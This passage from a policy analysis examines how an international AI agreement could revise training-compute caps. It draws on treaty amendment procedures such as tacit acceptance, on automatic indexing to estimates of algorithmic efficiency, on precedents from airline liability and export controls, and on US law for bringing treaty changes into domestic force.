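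Tacit acceptance could not have settled this dispute, because the governments disagreed about whether to adopt the framework, and tacit acceptance only removes the wait after adoption. It may also have made adoption harder. When every state must ratify, a reluctant government can let a text pass and then do nothing. Under tacit acceptance it has to object formally, and here an objection would have done little to protect its shipowners. MARPOL treats a party that refuses an amendment as a non-party for that amendment, and other parties may not treat a non-party's ships more favourably than their own. A government that disliked the charge therefore had good reason to fight the framework before adoption.

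Some of the trouble would have arisen under any procedure, because a global charge on emissions threatens oil producers' income and the United States objected to the charge itself as well as to how it would be adopted. But using a technical procedure let opponents also argue that governments had joined MARPOL to agree on pollution standards and had never agreed to pay into an international fund. Governments that had no objection to cleaner fuel could accept this argument.

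The procedure itself is also at some risk. If the committee had voted for explicit acceptance in October 2025, opponents of later amendments could have asked for the same treatment. BIMCO considered avoiding that precedent the most important result of the meeting. If governments in an AI agreement tried to create a new tax or ban a whole line of research through the procedure meant for updating a number, they might also lose the quick way of updating the number.

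### Computing capacity in place of tonnage

An AI agreement could copy the shipping rule but weight objections by computing capacity instead of tonnage. Shipping uses tonnage because a safety rule can't work without the support of the states where most ships are registered. A cap on training likewise depends on the states that have most of the chips.

Suppose the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15 percent and all other members together have 15 percent. With the shipping threshold of half, the United States could block any change alone, while China could not block one even if every member except the United States joined it. China would be unlikely to accept that. To give China a veto, negotiators would have to lower the threshold to 15 percent, which would also let the other members block a change by objecting together. If American capacity then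 grew enough to reduce China's share to 12 percent, China would lose its veto even though the treaty's text had not changed.

The weights would also be hard to measure and easy to distort. Owners can register ships in countries where they do little business, and Liberia and Panama have two of the largest registers. Both opposed the Net-Zero Framework, according to an observer quoted by cash.ch (2026). The United States has a small share of the world's registered tonnage, so it could not have stopped the framework with its own fleet and had to put pressure on other governments. AI companies can likewise put their data centres abroad. If the agreement counted chips by location, a small country hosting American companies' data centres could gain a large vote. A state could also gain influence by building more data centres, even though the agreement is meant to limit what people do with them.

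Naming the states with a veto, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty does, would be simpler. But a named state would keep its veto after falling behind, and a new leader would have none.

An opt-out would be more dangerous than a veto. In the example, if the United States opted out of a lower cap, 70 percent of computing capacity would remain under the old one. China would then probably opt out too, and the lower cap would bind only states that were unlikely to reach it. Bélanger and Morin count pairs of members to show how quickly a treaty can split. Six states make 15 pairs, and if two of them reject an amendment, the old text still governs nine pairs. For AI, counting pairs understates the damage, because the pair that matters most is the United States and China.

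The penalty that supports the opt-out system in shipping would also work unevenly for AI. A ship has to enter foreign ports, where officials can inspect it, but a developer can train a model without leaving the country. Members could refuse to sell chips to a state that opted out, or keep its models out of their markets. That might persuade a smaller state, but it would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

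Negotiators could let smaller states opt out of a change but provide that it takes effect only if neither leading state objects. Each leading state would effectively have a veto, so the two would still have to agree, but they would not need a new ratification each time. If the Senate had approved this procedure along with the treaty, and had not limited it to trivial changes, a president could accept a lower cap by letting the deadline for objections pass. A president could accept a much higher cap the same way, so negotiators might allow tacit acceptance for lowering the cap but require ratification for raising it.

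Waiting periods in existing treaties differ considerably. The table applies the earlier growth formula to the shortest wait each procedure allows, excluding the time to propose and negotiate the change. For the London Protocol, the table uses the 100 days that the 2006 change to the protocol's annex took.

| Procedure | Wait in months | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
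|---|---|---|---|
| London Protocol, annex | 3.3 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, annex | 8.9 | 2.4-fold | 4.7-fold |
| International Health Regulations | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| MARPOL, annex | 16 | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |
| SOLAS, annex | 18 | 5.9-fold | 23-fold |

If the parties can tolerate fourfold growth before a revision takes effect, the shipping procedures are too slow even at the slower growth rate. At the faster rate, only the Montreal and London procedures are quick enough. Shipbuilders need the long notice because they must redesign and refit ships. A developer needs less time to obey a lower cap on future training runs, although one that had already bought chips for a larger run would lose money.

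### Whether silence is consent

International law mostly binds states to what they have agreed to, and a government that says nothing has not clearly agreed. A small ministry that follows dozens of treaties may miss the deadline to object. Bélanger and Morin note the concern that states with little diplomatic capacity could be bound without their consent. A government may also stay silent about a change it dislikes because it does not want to be the only one to object.

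Laurence Helfer, in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008), treats rules that bind states without their specific agreement as a departure from the usual basis of international law, and asks why governments accept them. Nico Krisch, in *The Decay of Consent* (2014), finds that formal treaty-making still depends heavily on consent. He argues that when this makes treaty-making too slow, powerful states turn to informal groups or the UN Security Council, where weaker states may have even less say. Andrew Guzman, in *Against Consent* (2012), agrees that binding states without their specific agreement weakens consent, but thinks this is often worth it because a strict consent requirement lets a few states block rules that would help almost everyone.

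Defenders of tacit acceptance answer that states consented when they joined. They knew that silence would count as acceptance, they can object, and if the treaty allows no opt-out they can usually still leave. This is a good answer for SOLAS. A government that ratified it in 1980 could expect the committee to revise the rules on lifeboats, and agreeing in advance saved it from having to ratify each revision.

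The strength of this answer depends on what a government could reasonably have expected at the start. The delegations that said the shipping fund fell outside Annex VI were making this point, although some had other reasons for opposing the fund. The parties to an AI cap could make their original consent more definite by setting a range, say 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, within which the fast procedure applies. A state that had ratified the range could not easily claim to be surprised by a cut from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴.

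The concern that small ministries would miss a deadline hardly applies to the United States or China. The harder problem for the United States is domestic, because the president's silence would bind the country without a new vote in Congress. A shorter objection period makes this worse. In 2022 the World Health Assembly cut the period for rejecting amendments to the International Health Regulations from eighteen months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change and kept the longer period.

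The Dutch government can submit a treaty to parliament for tacit approval, which takes effect unless either chamber, or a fifth of its members, asks for a full debate within 30 days. Congress could write a similar rule into its approval of an AI agreement, requiring the president to object to a new cap if both houses voted against it before the deadline for objections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 90-day objection period would be long enough for such a vote, but only if the leaders of both houses wanted to hold one.

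## Automatic indexing or decision by a body: how to revise AI thresholds

Tacit acceptance shortens the wait after governments adopt a new cap, but someone still has to work out what the new cap should be. A treaty can give that job to a body or use automatic indexing, in which a formula agreed in advance changes the cap on a set date, the way many pensions rise with consumer prices.

### How a fixed cap drifts

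The earlier illustration assumed that developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. In general, if they need g times less each year, a cap of T₀ allows after t years what would have taken

T₀ × g^t

at signing. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to T₀ / g^t.

If g is 3, as in that illustration, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years allow models that once took 27 times as much compute. If g is 6, the factor is 216, and the cap would allow models that once took 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. At the higher rate, a cap set at a hundredth of that size would allow models as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today in under three years.

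The cost of reaching the cap falls even faster, because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts g at about 3 and the yearly growth in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times. At these rates, the cost of a given capability falls almost fourfold a year, or about 59-fold in three years. With g at about 3, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, owned by more and more companies.

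### How fast efficiency improves

Nobody can observe g directly, and the error bars on estimates of it run from about 1.1 to 300, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. To estimate how much the score rises with compute alone, it used families of models that one company had trained by the same method at different sizes. Newer models scored higher than their compute could explain, and the paper converted the excess into compute saved, with a central estimate of a factor of 6. But it had only three families, all from Meta. Two gave estimates of 4 and 5, the third gave 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50.

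The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) arrived at higher estimates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how fast the lowest training compute used to reach a given score fell. The median across score levels was 16× per year, and a weighted average was 60×. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and a high g supports its case for strict limits, though the data came from other organisations.

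MIRI's "catch-up" rate measures how quickly developers match a capability that others have already reached. This is arguably the right rate to use for a cap, because models above the cap already exist and the worry is that developers will match them while staying below it. But catch-up depends partly on distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. If a cap stopped developers from building larger models, they would eventually run out of better models to copy.

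At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and arrived at about 2.5. The lowest of the four, about 1.1, came from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). To test where the gains had come from, the researchers removed recent inventions from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain, while an earlier study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

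Most of the rest seems to come from inventions that help more in larger training runs. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The design it replaced needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and one other change of this kind. They had to extrapolate a long way, from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP.

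Much of the measured progress in efficiency may have happened because developers kept moving to bigger training runs, which a cap would prevent. If so, efficiency below the cap would improve more slowly than the published estimates suggest, and a formula based on those estimates would lower the cap too fast.

| Estimate | g per year | Growth in three years | Cap that holds capability constant, starting from 10²⁴ |
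|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 | 16-fold | 6.4 × 10²² |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1,000-fold | 10²¹ |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 4,100-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

### Two indexes that move apart

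Governments could also index a threshold to the size of the largest training run so far. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so this threshold would rise while one indexed to efficiency fell. Suppose both thresholds start at 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, and efficiency triples each year (g = 3). After three years, the threshold indexed to efficiency would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the one indexed to size would be 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 3,000 times as high.

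Indexing to size makes sense for a duty such as reporting, where a regulator with limited staff wants to cover the few most advanced models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

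| Year | All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the last column counts only each year's releases. Even when only new models are counted, the medians imply that about 48 would pass 10²⁵ in 2028, against 15 near the frontier. The forecasts are uncertain: the 90 percent interval for the total above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 runs from 103 to 306, and the underlying database leaves out many smaller models. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell inside their intervals, though some were wide.

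Indexing a cap to the size of the largest training run is close to useless. If every state obeys the cap, the largest run stops growing, so the cap stays where it is and goes out of date like any fixed number. If a state outside the agreement trains a much larger model, the cap rises for every state that kept to it.

The United States briefly had a threshold tied to other developers' models. In January 2025, Joe Biden's administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights, or learned numbers, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models less powerful than the best openly published one, since restricting a model's weights does little good if rivals can download a better model. As open models improved, the exemption would have covered more powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would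 rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the moving threshold was never tested in practice.

An AI cap should not copy that exemption. A dangerous model does not become safer when someone publishes a similar one, and any developer who wanted a looser cap could get one by publishing a stronger model.

### Computation after the main training run

Both indexes also miss the compute that developers use after the main training run. This stage, called post-training, includes teaching a model to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some tests. Companies publish so little about post-training that the estimates of g mostly leave it out. A treaty can count post-training compute towards the cap, as California's law does for its threshold, but the estimate of g in the formula would still be too low.

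Developers can also use more compute each time a model answers a question. Tadepalli cites a rough estimate that training with ten to a hundred times more compute cuts the compute needed per answer about tenfold. If this also works in reverse, a developer under a cap could train with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute and make up the difference by using ten times more on each answer. That would be expensive for a product with millions of users, but a government with a few important problems to solve could afford it.

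A separate threshold for the compute used to run a model would also drift. Among open models, better algorithms cut the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions about 3.2-fold a year, according to figures Tadepalli collects. Total price declines, which also reflect cheaper hardware, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test.

### Airline liability as a precedent

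Treaties on airlines' liability to passengers have used both a fixed number and a formula to set limits. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what an airline normally owed for a passenger's death to 125,000 gold francs. Its drafters defined the franc as a weight of gold so that no single currency's inflation could erode the limit. At the official gold price of $35 an ounce, the limit was about $8,300.

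By the 1960s that limit was very little compensation for a death. A protocol of 1955 had doubled it, but the United States, the convention's most important member, stayed out of the protocol for decades. In 1965 it gave notice that it would leave the convention because the limit was too low. It withdrew the notice the next year, just before it took effect, after airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 on flights to and from the country.

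Then governments stopped fixing the price of gold. In January 1980 gold passed $800 an ounce, and at that price the 1929 limit was worth about $190,000. Courts had to choose between the old official price and the market price, and different countries chose differently. The drafters had picked gold for its stability, which depended on governments fixing its price.

The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced gold with special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit the International Monetary Fund values from a basket of major currencies. Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, calculates inflation in the countries whose currencies make up the basket. If prices have risen by more than 10 percent since the last revision, ICAO notifies the parties of new limits. These take effect six months later unless a majority of the parties disapprove within three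 months. If a majority disapproves, the parties meet to decide.

In 2024 the Montreal Convention's liability limits rose by 17.9 percent. ICAO notified states of the increase on 28 June, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2024)403*. The convention had 140 parties, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), so stopping the change would have required 71 objections. ICAO later reported that no majority had disapproved. On 28 December the limit on what an airline must pay for a death or injury without proof of fault rose from 128,821 to 151,880 SDRs, or about $200,000. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* lists the original limit as 100,000 SDRs.

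The formula works partly because an error of one percentage point would change the limit by only about $2,000. Statistics offices measure prices for many other purposes, and airlines cannot influence the result. Governments also agree that the formula should preserve the purchasing power of the compensation. An AI agreement has no equivalent of a consumer price index, and governments may not agree on whether its thresholds should hold constant the level of danger, the number of models covered or each country's distance from its rivals.

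The timetable would also need to be much shorter. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), it improves by 10 percent in about a month and 243-fold in the five years between reviews.

### Thresholds that officials and legislators revise

The European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which officials can change. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can use other evidence to designate a model below the threshold as one that does. An outdated threshold does less harm than an outdated cap would, because officials can correct for it model by model.

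The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. This resembles tacit acceptance between states, except that the power to object belongs to two institutions instead of dozens of governments.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. More efficient algorithms seem to justify a lower threshold, since they make smaller training runs more capable. But if the state of the art moves to larger runs, the same wording could justify a higher one. The legislators left the Commission to choose whether to index the threshold to algorithmic efficiency or to the size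 of state-of-the-art runs.

The Commission left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP when the duties took effect in August 2025, although Kumar and Manning had counted about 30 public models above it that April. In guidelines issued in July, the Commission had set 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Officials can revise guidelines more easily than a delegated act because guidelines do not go through the objection procedure, but guidelines lack a delegated act's binding force.

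Only California's legislature can change the state's 10²⁶ threshold, by passing a new law. Under Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, the state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation from 2027.

The United States has a longer record of revising thresholds for computers. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The president could raise the limit, but each increase could take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. By 1999 desktop machines were approaching the limit, and Apple advertised its new Power Mac as a computer the government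 treated as a supercomputer. The first increase, to 6,500, took effect in January 2000. Later that year Congress cut the wait to 60 days, and by March 2002 the limit had reached 190,000.

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over two years. Faster chips account for only part of this, because the original limit was already out of date. The wait gave Congress time to object to a loosening, but it also left officials policing ordinary office machines. In 2000, Congress's auditors found a worse problem, which no change to the limit could fix. A buyer could link many computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a controlled one. A training cap has the same weakness if a developer can split a large run into parts and report each one separately.

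### Where formulas and decisions go wrong

An indexing formula changes the threshold on a scheduled date even if governments are distracted or deadlocked, and developers can plan for it. A company that orders chips two years ahead would know what it could lawfully do with them. If a body set the threshold instead, the company would have to guess what the next meeting would decide and would have good reason to lobby.

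The price of this predictability is that the formula repeats any error in its rate every year. If the treaty uses a rate h while the true rate is g, then after t years the cap is wrong by a factor of

(g / h)^t.

Suppose negotiators choose an annual rate of 10-fold, Epoch AI's best guess. After three years, the cap would be 125 times too loose if the true rate is 50-fold, or 125 times too strict if it is 2-fold. After six months, the error would be only about 2.2-fold either way, so the parties need to re-estimate the rate often.

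An imperfect formula can still be better than none. A fixed cap is equivalent to indexing with h = 1, and after t years it is wrong by a factor of g^t. If a cap that is ten times too strict is as bad as one that is ten times too loose, indexing is more accurate than a fixed cap whenever h is between 1 and g². A rate of 3 would therefore improve on a fixed cap if the true rate is above about 1.7, as it is in all the pooled and central estimates in the table. But if the true rate under a cap were 1.1, as the low estimate from small models might suggest, a rate of 3 would make the cap about 20 times too strict in three years.

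The true rate may also change. AI systems already do some AI research, and Tadepalli models whether this could make progress accelerate without more chips or researchers. That requires each doubling of research effort to at least double efficiency, and the central estimate is that it multiplies efficiency by 2.1. It also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. If progress did accelerate this way, a formula with a constant rate would fall behind when the cap mattered most.

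Both automatic indexing and decisions by an expert body are open to manipulation. If a cap falls as efficiency rises, developers would gain from hiding their best methods, and they hold most of the data on efficiency. If the threshold instead follows the size of training runs, one wasteful run could raise it for everyone. Airlines, by contrast, cannot change the inflation rate by withholding data on their fares. An expert body can notice and correct for such manipulation, but governments can appoint friendly experts or threaten before a vote to leave the agreement.

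### A default that experts can override

Each method partly compensates for the other's weaknesses, so an agreement could combine them. The cap would fall by default at a modest rate, say threefold a year in six-monthly steps. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would become 5.8 × 10²³ after the first step and 3.3 × 10²³ after the second. Before each step, an expert body would publish a new estimate of g and could set a different cap within limits written into the treaty, for example between a quarter of the default and four times the default. If the United States or China rejected the body's figure, the default would apply.

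A falling default changes what happens when the two governments disagree. In the earlier example of veto players, a cap between the American president's 10²⁴ and the Chinese leadership's 10²⁵ stayed where it was. With a falling default, the cap drops unless both governments agree to stop it, so the one that wants a looser cap has to persuade the other. That government would anticipate this and might insist on a slower default before signing. Even a slow default would probably keep the cap closer to its purpose than a deadlock would.

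The experts would also have better data than today's researchers, who mostly have to guess how much compute companies used. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which inspectors would monitor medium-sized training runs and enforce a cap on large ones. They expect this monitoring to show a technical body how fast algorithms are improving despite the treaty. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. If that worked, g would fall, and the body would need to slow the default down.

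Six months is too long to wait if somebody discovers a method that makes training ten times cheaper. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately when inaction poses a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto.

Speed matters because the data centre in the earlier example could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. An emergency cut could stop such a run partway through, whereas a 90-day objection period would leave time for many such runs. The 30-day limit makes it easier for governments to trust one official with this power. Either government can restore the old cap by refusing to extend the cut, so the power guarantees only a month for negotiation. Negotiators could limit the power to tightening the cap, since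 a delay in loosening it is unlikely to be an emergency. They would also have to stop the official from reissuing an expired cut without new evidence.

Lowering the cap can work only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. A cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach that level in a little over four years if it fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell tenfold a year. Below that level, inspectors would be looking for equipment that a small company could keep in a back room. The formula therefore needs a floor, and before the cap reaches it, the parties would have to agree on another control, such as limits on who may own chips or on research into better algorithms.

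## Carrying a changed annex into domestic law

A treaty's fast procedure may bind the United States to a lower training cap on a set date, but American developers are bound only by American law. Until a statute or regulation contains the new cap, they can lawfully keep training up to the old one. If they did, the United States would be breaching the treaty, and the government might have no legal power to stop them.

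A legislature can close this gap in three ways. It can pass a new statute for each change, pass one statute that lets an official adopt later changes by regulation, or use dynamic incorporation, in which domestic law refers to the international text as amended from time to time. Under this third approach, a change to the annex becomes domestic law without further domestic action.

| Route | Example | From international adoption to domestic law |
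|---|---|---|
| New statute | US criminal law for the nuclear-material amendment, 2015 | 119 months |
| Regulation | US rule on faster cuts to HCFCs, 2009 | 27 months |
| Regulation | US rule on exemptions for methyl bromide, 2004 | 9 months |
| Dynamic incorporation | UK shipping regulations | No delay beyond the treaty's own waiting period |

These are single cases and can't show what is typical. The first of the faster cuts to HCFCs wasn't due until January 2010, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its rule about two weeks before then, so the distant deadline partly explains the 27 months.

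### Treaty decisions in American courts

The leading American case on this problem is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (NRDC v. EPA), decided in 2006 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations. It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required richer countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved at their meetings.

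In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses for the United States. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption, with the rest to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that governments should take available stocks into account when authorising these uses. The EPA's rule that December permitted the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had ignored the parties' conditions. There was evidence that American stocks were at least as large as the whole allowance.

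The court ruled against the NRDC because the parties' decisions were not "law" that a federal court could enforce. As an example, the judges imagined that the Senate approved a treaty with France and Germany to save fossil fuel, and that the three governments later agreed at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that this agreement had changed American speed limits.

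The judges also wanted to avoid a constitutional question. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. They therefore read the treaty as creating an "ongoing international political commitment". Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) asked in its subtitle whether such decisions are really only political commitments. The phrase is open to objection because a decision can bind a government internationally even if that government's courts will not enforce it. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States but was not automatically enforceable in American courts.

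NRDC v. EPA leaves open whether a lowered AI cap would take effect in American law. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions on methyl bromide were not adjustments, which are changes to quantities and deadlines made under a procedure in the Protocol. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments and any amendments in force, so the case for treating adjustments as domestic law is much stronger. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". An AI cap changed through a procedure described in both the treaty and the American statute would look more like an adjustment than a critical-use decision.

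The Clean Air Act also shows how Congress can stop later changes from reaching domestic law. After the parties set the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties had later brought the deadline forward, that wording would have stopped the EPA from enforcing the new date. A statute that adopted an AI cap as it stood on the day of signing would have the same effect.

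### How much Congress may delegate

American courts apply a nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give its legislative power to anyone else. Congress may let officials fill in a law's details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) notes.

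The Court applied the test again in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies for a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every three months a private company estimates what the fund will need, and the commission uses the estimate to set the charge. A campaign group argued that Congress had given away its power to the commission, which had then given it to the company. The Court rejected both claims by six votes to three.

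Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court makes three points that would help defend an AI statute. First, Congress must set out a general policy and the boundaries of the official's power, but it need not set a numerical limit, even for a charge that resembles a tax. Second, Congress may let the content of a programme change with technology. The statute described the subsidised services as "evolving", and Kagan observed that a programme defined as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. Third, an outside body may supply the figures if they can't take effect without the agency's approval, even if the agency rarely changes them.

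The outside body in that case was a company the commission supervised, and Congress could not supervise an international organisation in the same way. But the Court's reasoning gives Congress an obvious model, where the treaty body proposes a cap and an American official decides whether to adopt it.

The more power Congress hands over, the more guidance it must give. Kagan contrasted rules that affect the whole national economy with technical ones, such as the definition of a country grain elevator. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, all three main opinions in the case stress this proportionality. A training cap would bind only a few companies directly, but it could affect much of the economy, so it would be safer to write the statute as though a court will demand more guidance.

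Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the doctrine has played an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. He also said that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in those fields. Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not let an agency make a decision of great political or economic importance unless the statute clearly says so. But Kavanaugh wrote only for himself. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), which held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise tariffs, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine even though the president had invoked foreign affairs. An AI statute should therefore explicitly grant the power to lower the cap.

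A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the Supreme Court has lost interest in a stricter nondelegation doctrine, probably because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. These include the major questions doctrine and the end of judicial deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. For an AI agreement, this makes poor drafting a bigger legal risk than delegation, at least where an American official makes the final decision.

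### The argument over international bodies

Delegation to an international body raises concerns that delegation to an American agency does not, because the president can't dismiss other governments' representatives and American voters have no say over them. To address these concerns, Curtis Bradley proposed in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003) a presumption that international bodies' decisions have no domestic force until Congress or an authorised official acts. NRDC v. EPA comes close to applying that presumption.

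Swaine was less concerned in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), which the D.C. Circuit cited as part of the debate. He thought such delegations could generally be reconciled with the Constitution and might even disperse power that would otherwise collect in the federal government. Oona Hathaway argued in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2008) that critics exaggerate how much delegation reduces sovereignty. States agree to delegate because they get something in return, and they usually keep ways to limit or end the delegation.

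The three disagree more about how worried to be than about practice. All of them could accept a statute that had an American official adopt each new cap. They would be more likely to disagree about a statute that made the treaty body's number automatically binding on American companies, especially if the United States could be outvoted. The objection would be weaker if the agreement gave the United States a veto, since no new cap could then take effect over the president's opposition.

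### American statutes that follow treaties

Congress has already written laws that keep up with changing treaty lists. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a United Nations commission can vote to add a drug to the list that governments must control. Section 811(d) of the Controlled Substances Act sets out the American process for responding, which starts before the vote. The health secretary publishes the proposal, invites comments and recommends a position, which the American delegate must follow in the negotiations.

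If the commission lists the drug, the health secretary checks whether existing American controls are strict enough. If they aren't, the government can begin its ordinary procedure for controlling a drug, or use the treaty's procedures to seek a review or limit what it accepts. If the ordinary procedure will not finish in time, the attorney general must issue a temporary order that puts the drug in one of the two least restrictive American schedules, whichever is enough to meet the treaty's minimum requirements.

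An American official therefore makes the order, but can't refuse by delaying it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this provision, but in *Touby v. United States* (1991) it unanimously upheld the attorney general's power under a neighbouring provision to ban dangerous new drugs temporarily, even though people can go to prison for breaking such a ban.

The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which carries out the ship-pollution convention MARPOL, goes further. It defines the convention to include amendments that have entered into force for the United States, and makes it unlawful to violate the convention. A knowing violation is a felony. This is dynamic incorporation, although the executive branch can still keep a change out. For most annexes, the secretary of state can accept or reject an amendment after consulting the Coast Guard or the EPA, without going back to the Senate. Changes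 to the convention's main text still need the Senate's consent.

Prosecutors regularly enforce the act against shipowners, which is some evidence that dynamic incorporation can work in the United States. But most of the prosecutions concern old rules against dumping oil and keeping false records, so courts have had little reason to ask whether a recent amendment could create a new crime. An AI developer facing the loss of a billion-dollar project would raise that question immediately.

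The Stockholm Convention shows what can happen when Congress can't agree on a procedure. The United States signed the treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals in 2001, and George W. Bush sent it to the Senate the next year. American law already restricted most of the original twelve chemicals, so the main argument was over those the parties might add later. Environmental groups wanted to require the EPA to respond to each new listing. Industry groups and their allies in Congress wanted the agency to be free to refuse after weighing costs and benefits. Congress considered several bills but passed none, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

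This happened even though the treaty would have let the United States decide on every new chemical separately. Under Article 25, a state can declare when it joins that an addition will bind it only if it ratifies that addition. Australia, China and India all made such declarations, which let them leave so many of the new chemicals unaccepted. The opt-in clause meant that no foreign majority could impose a listing on the United States, but it left open who inside the United States would choose, and by what standard. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise win their country complete control over later changes and still lose ratification, because senators might disagree about which agency would use that control.

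### Britain, Germany and China

The United Kingdom explicitly allows dynamic incorporation in shipping law. Section 306A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, which Parliament added in 2015, lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". The regulations can also specify when a change counts as taking effect and cover a replacement instrument.

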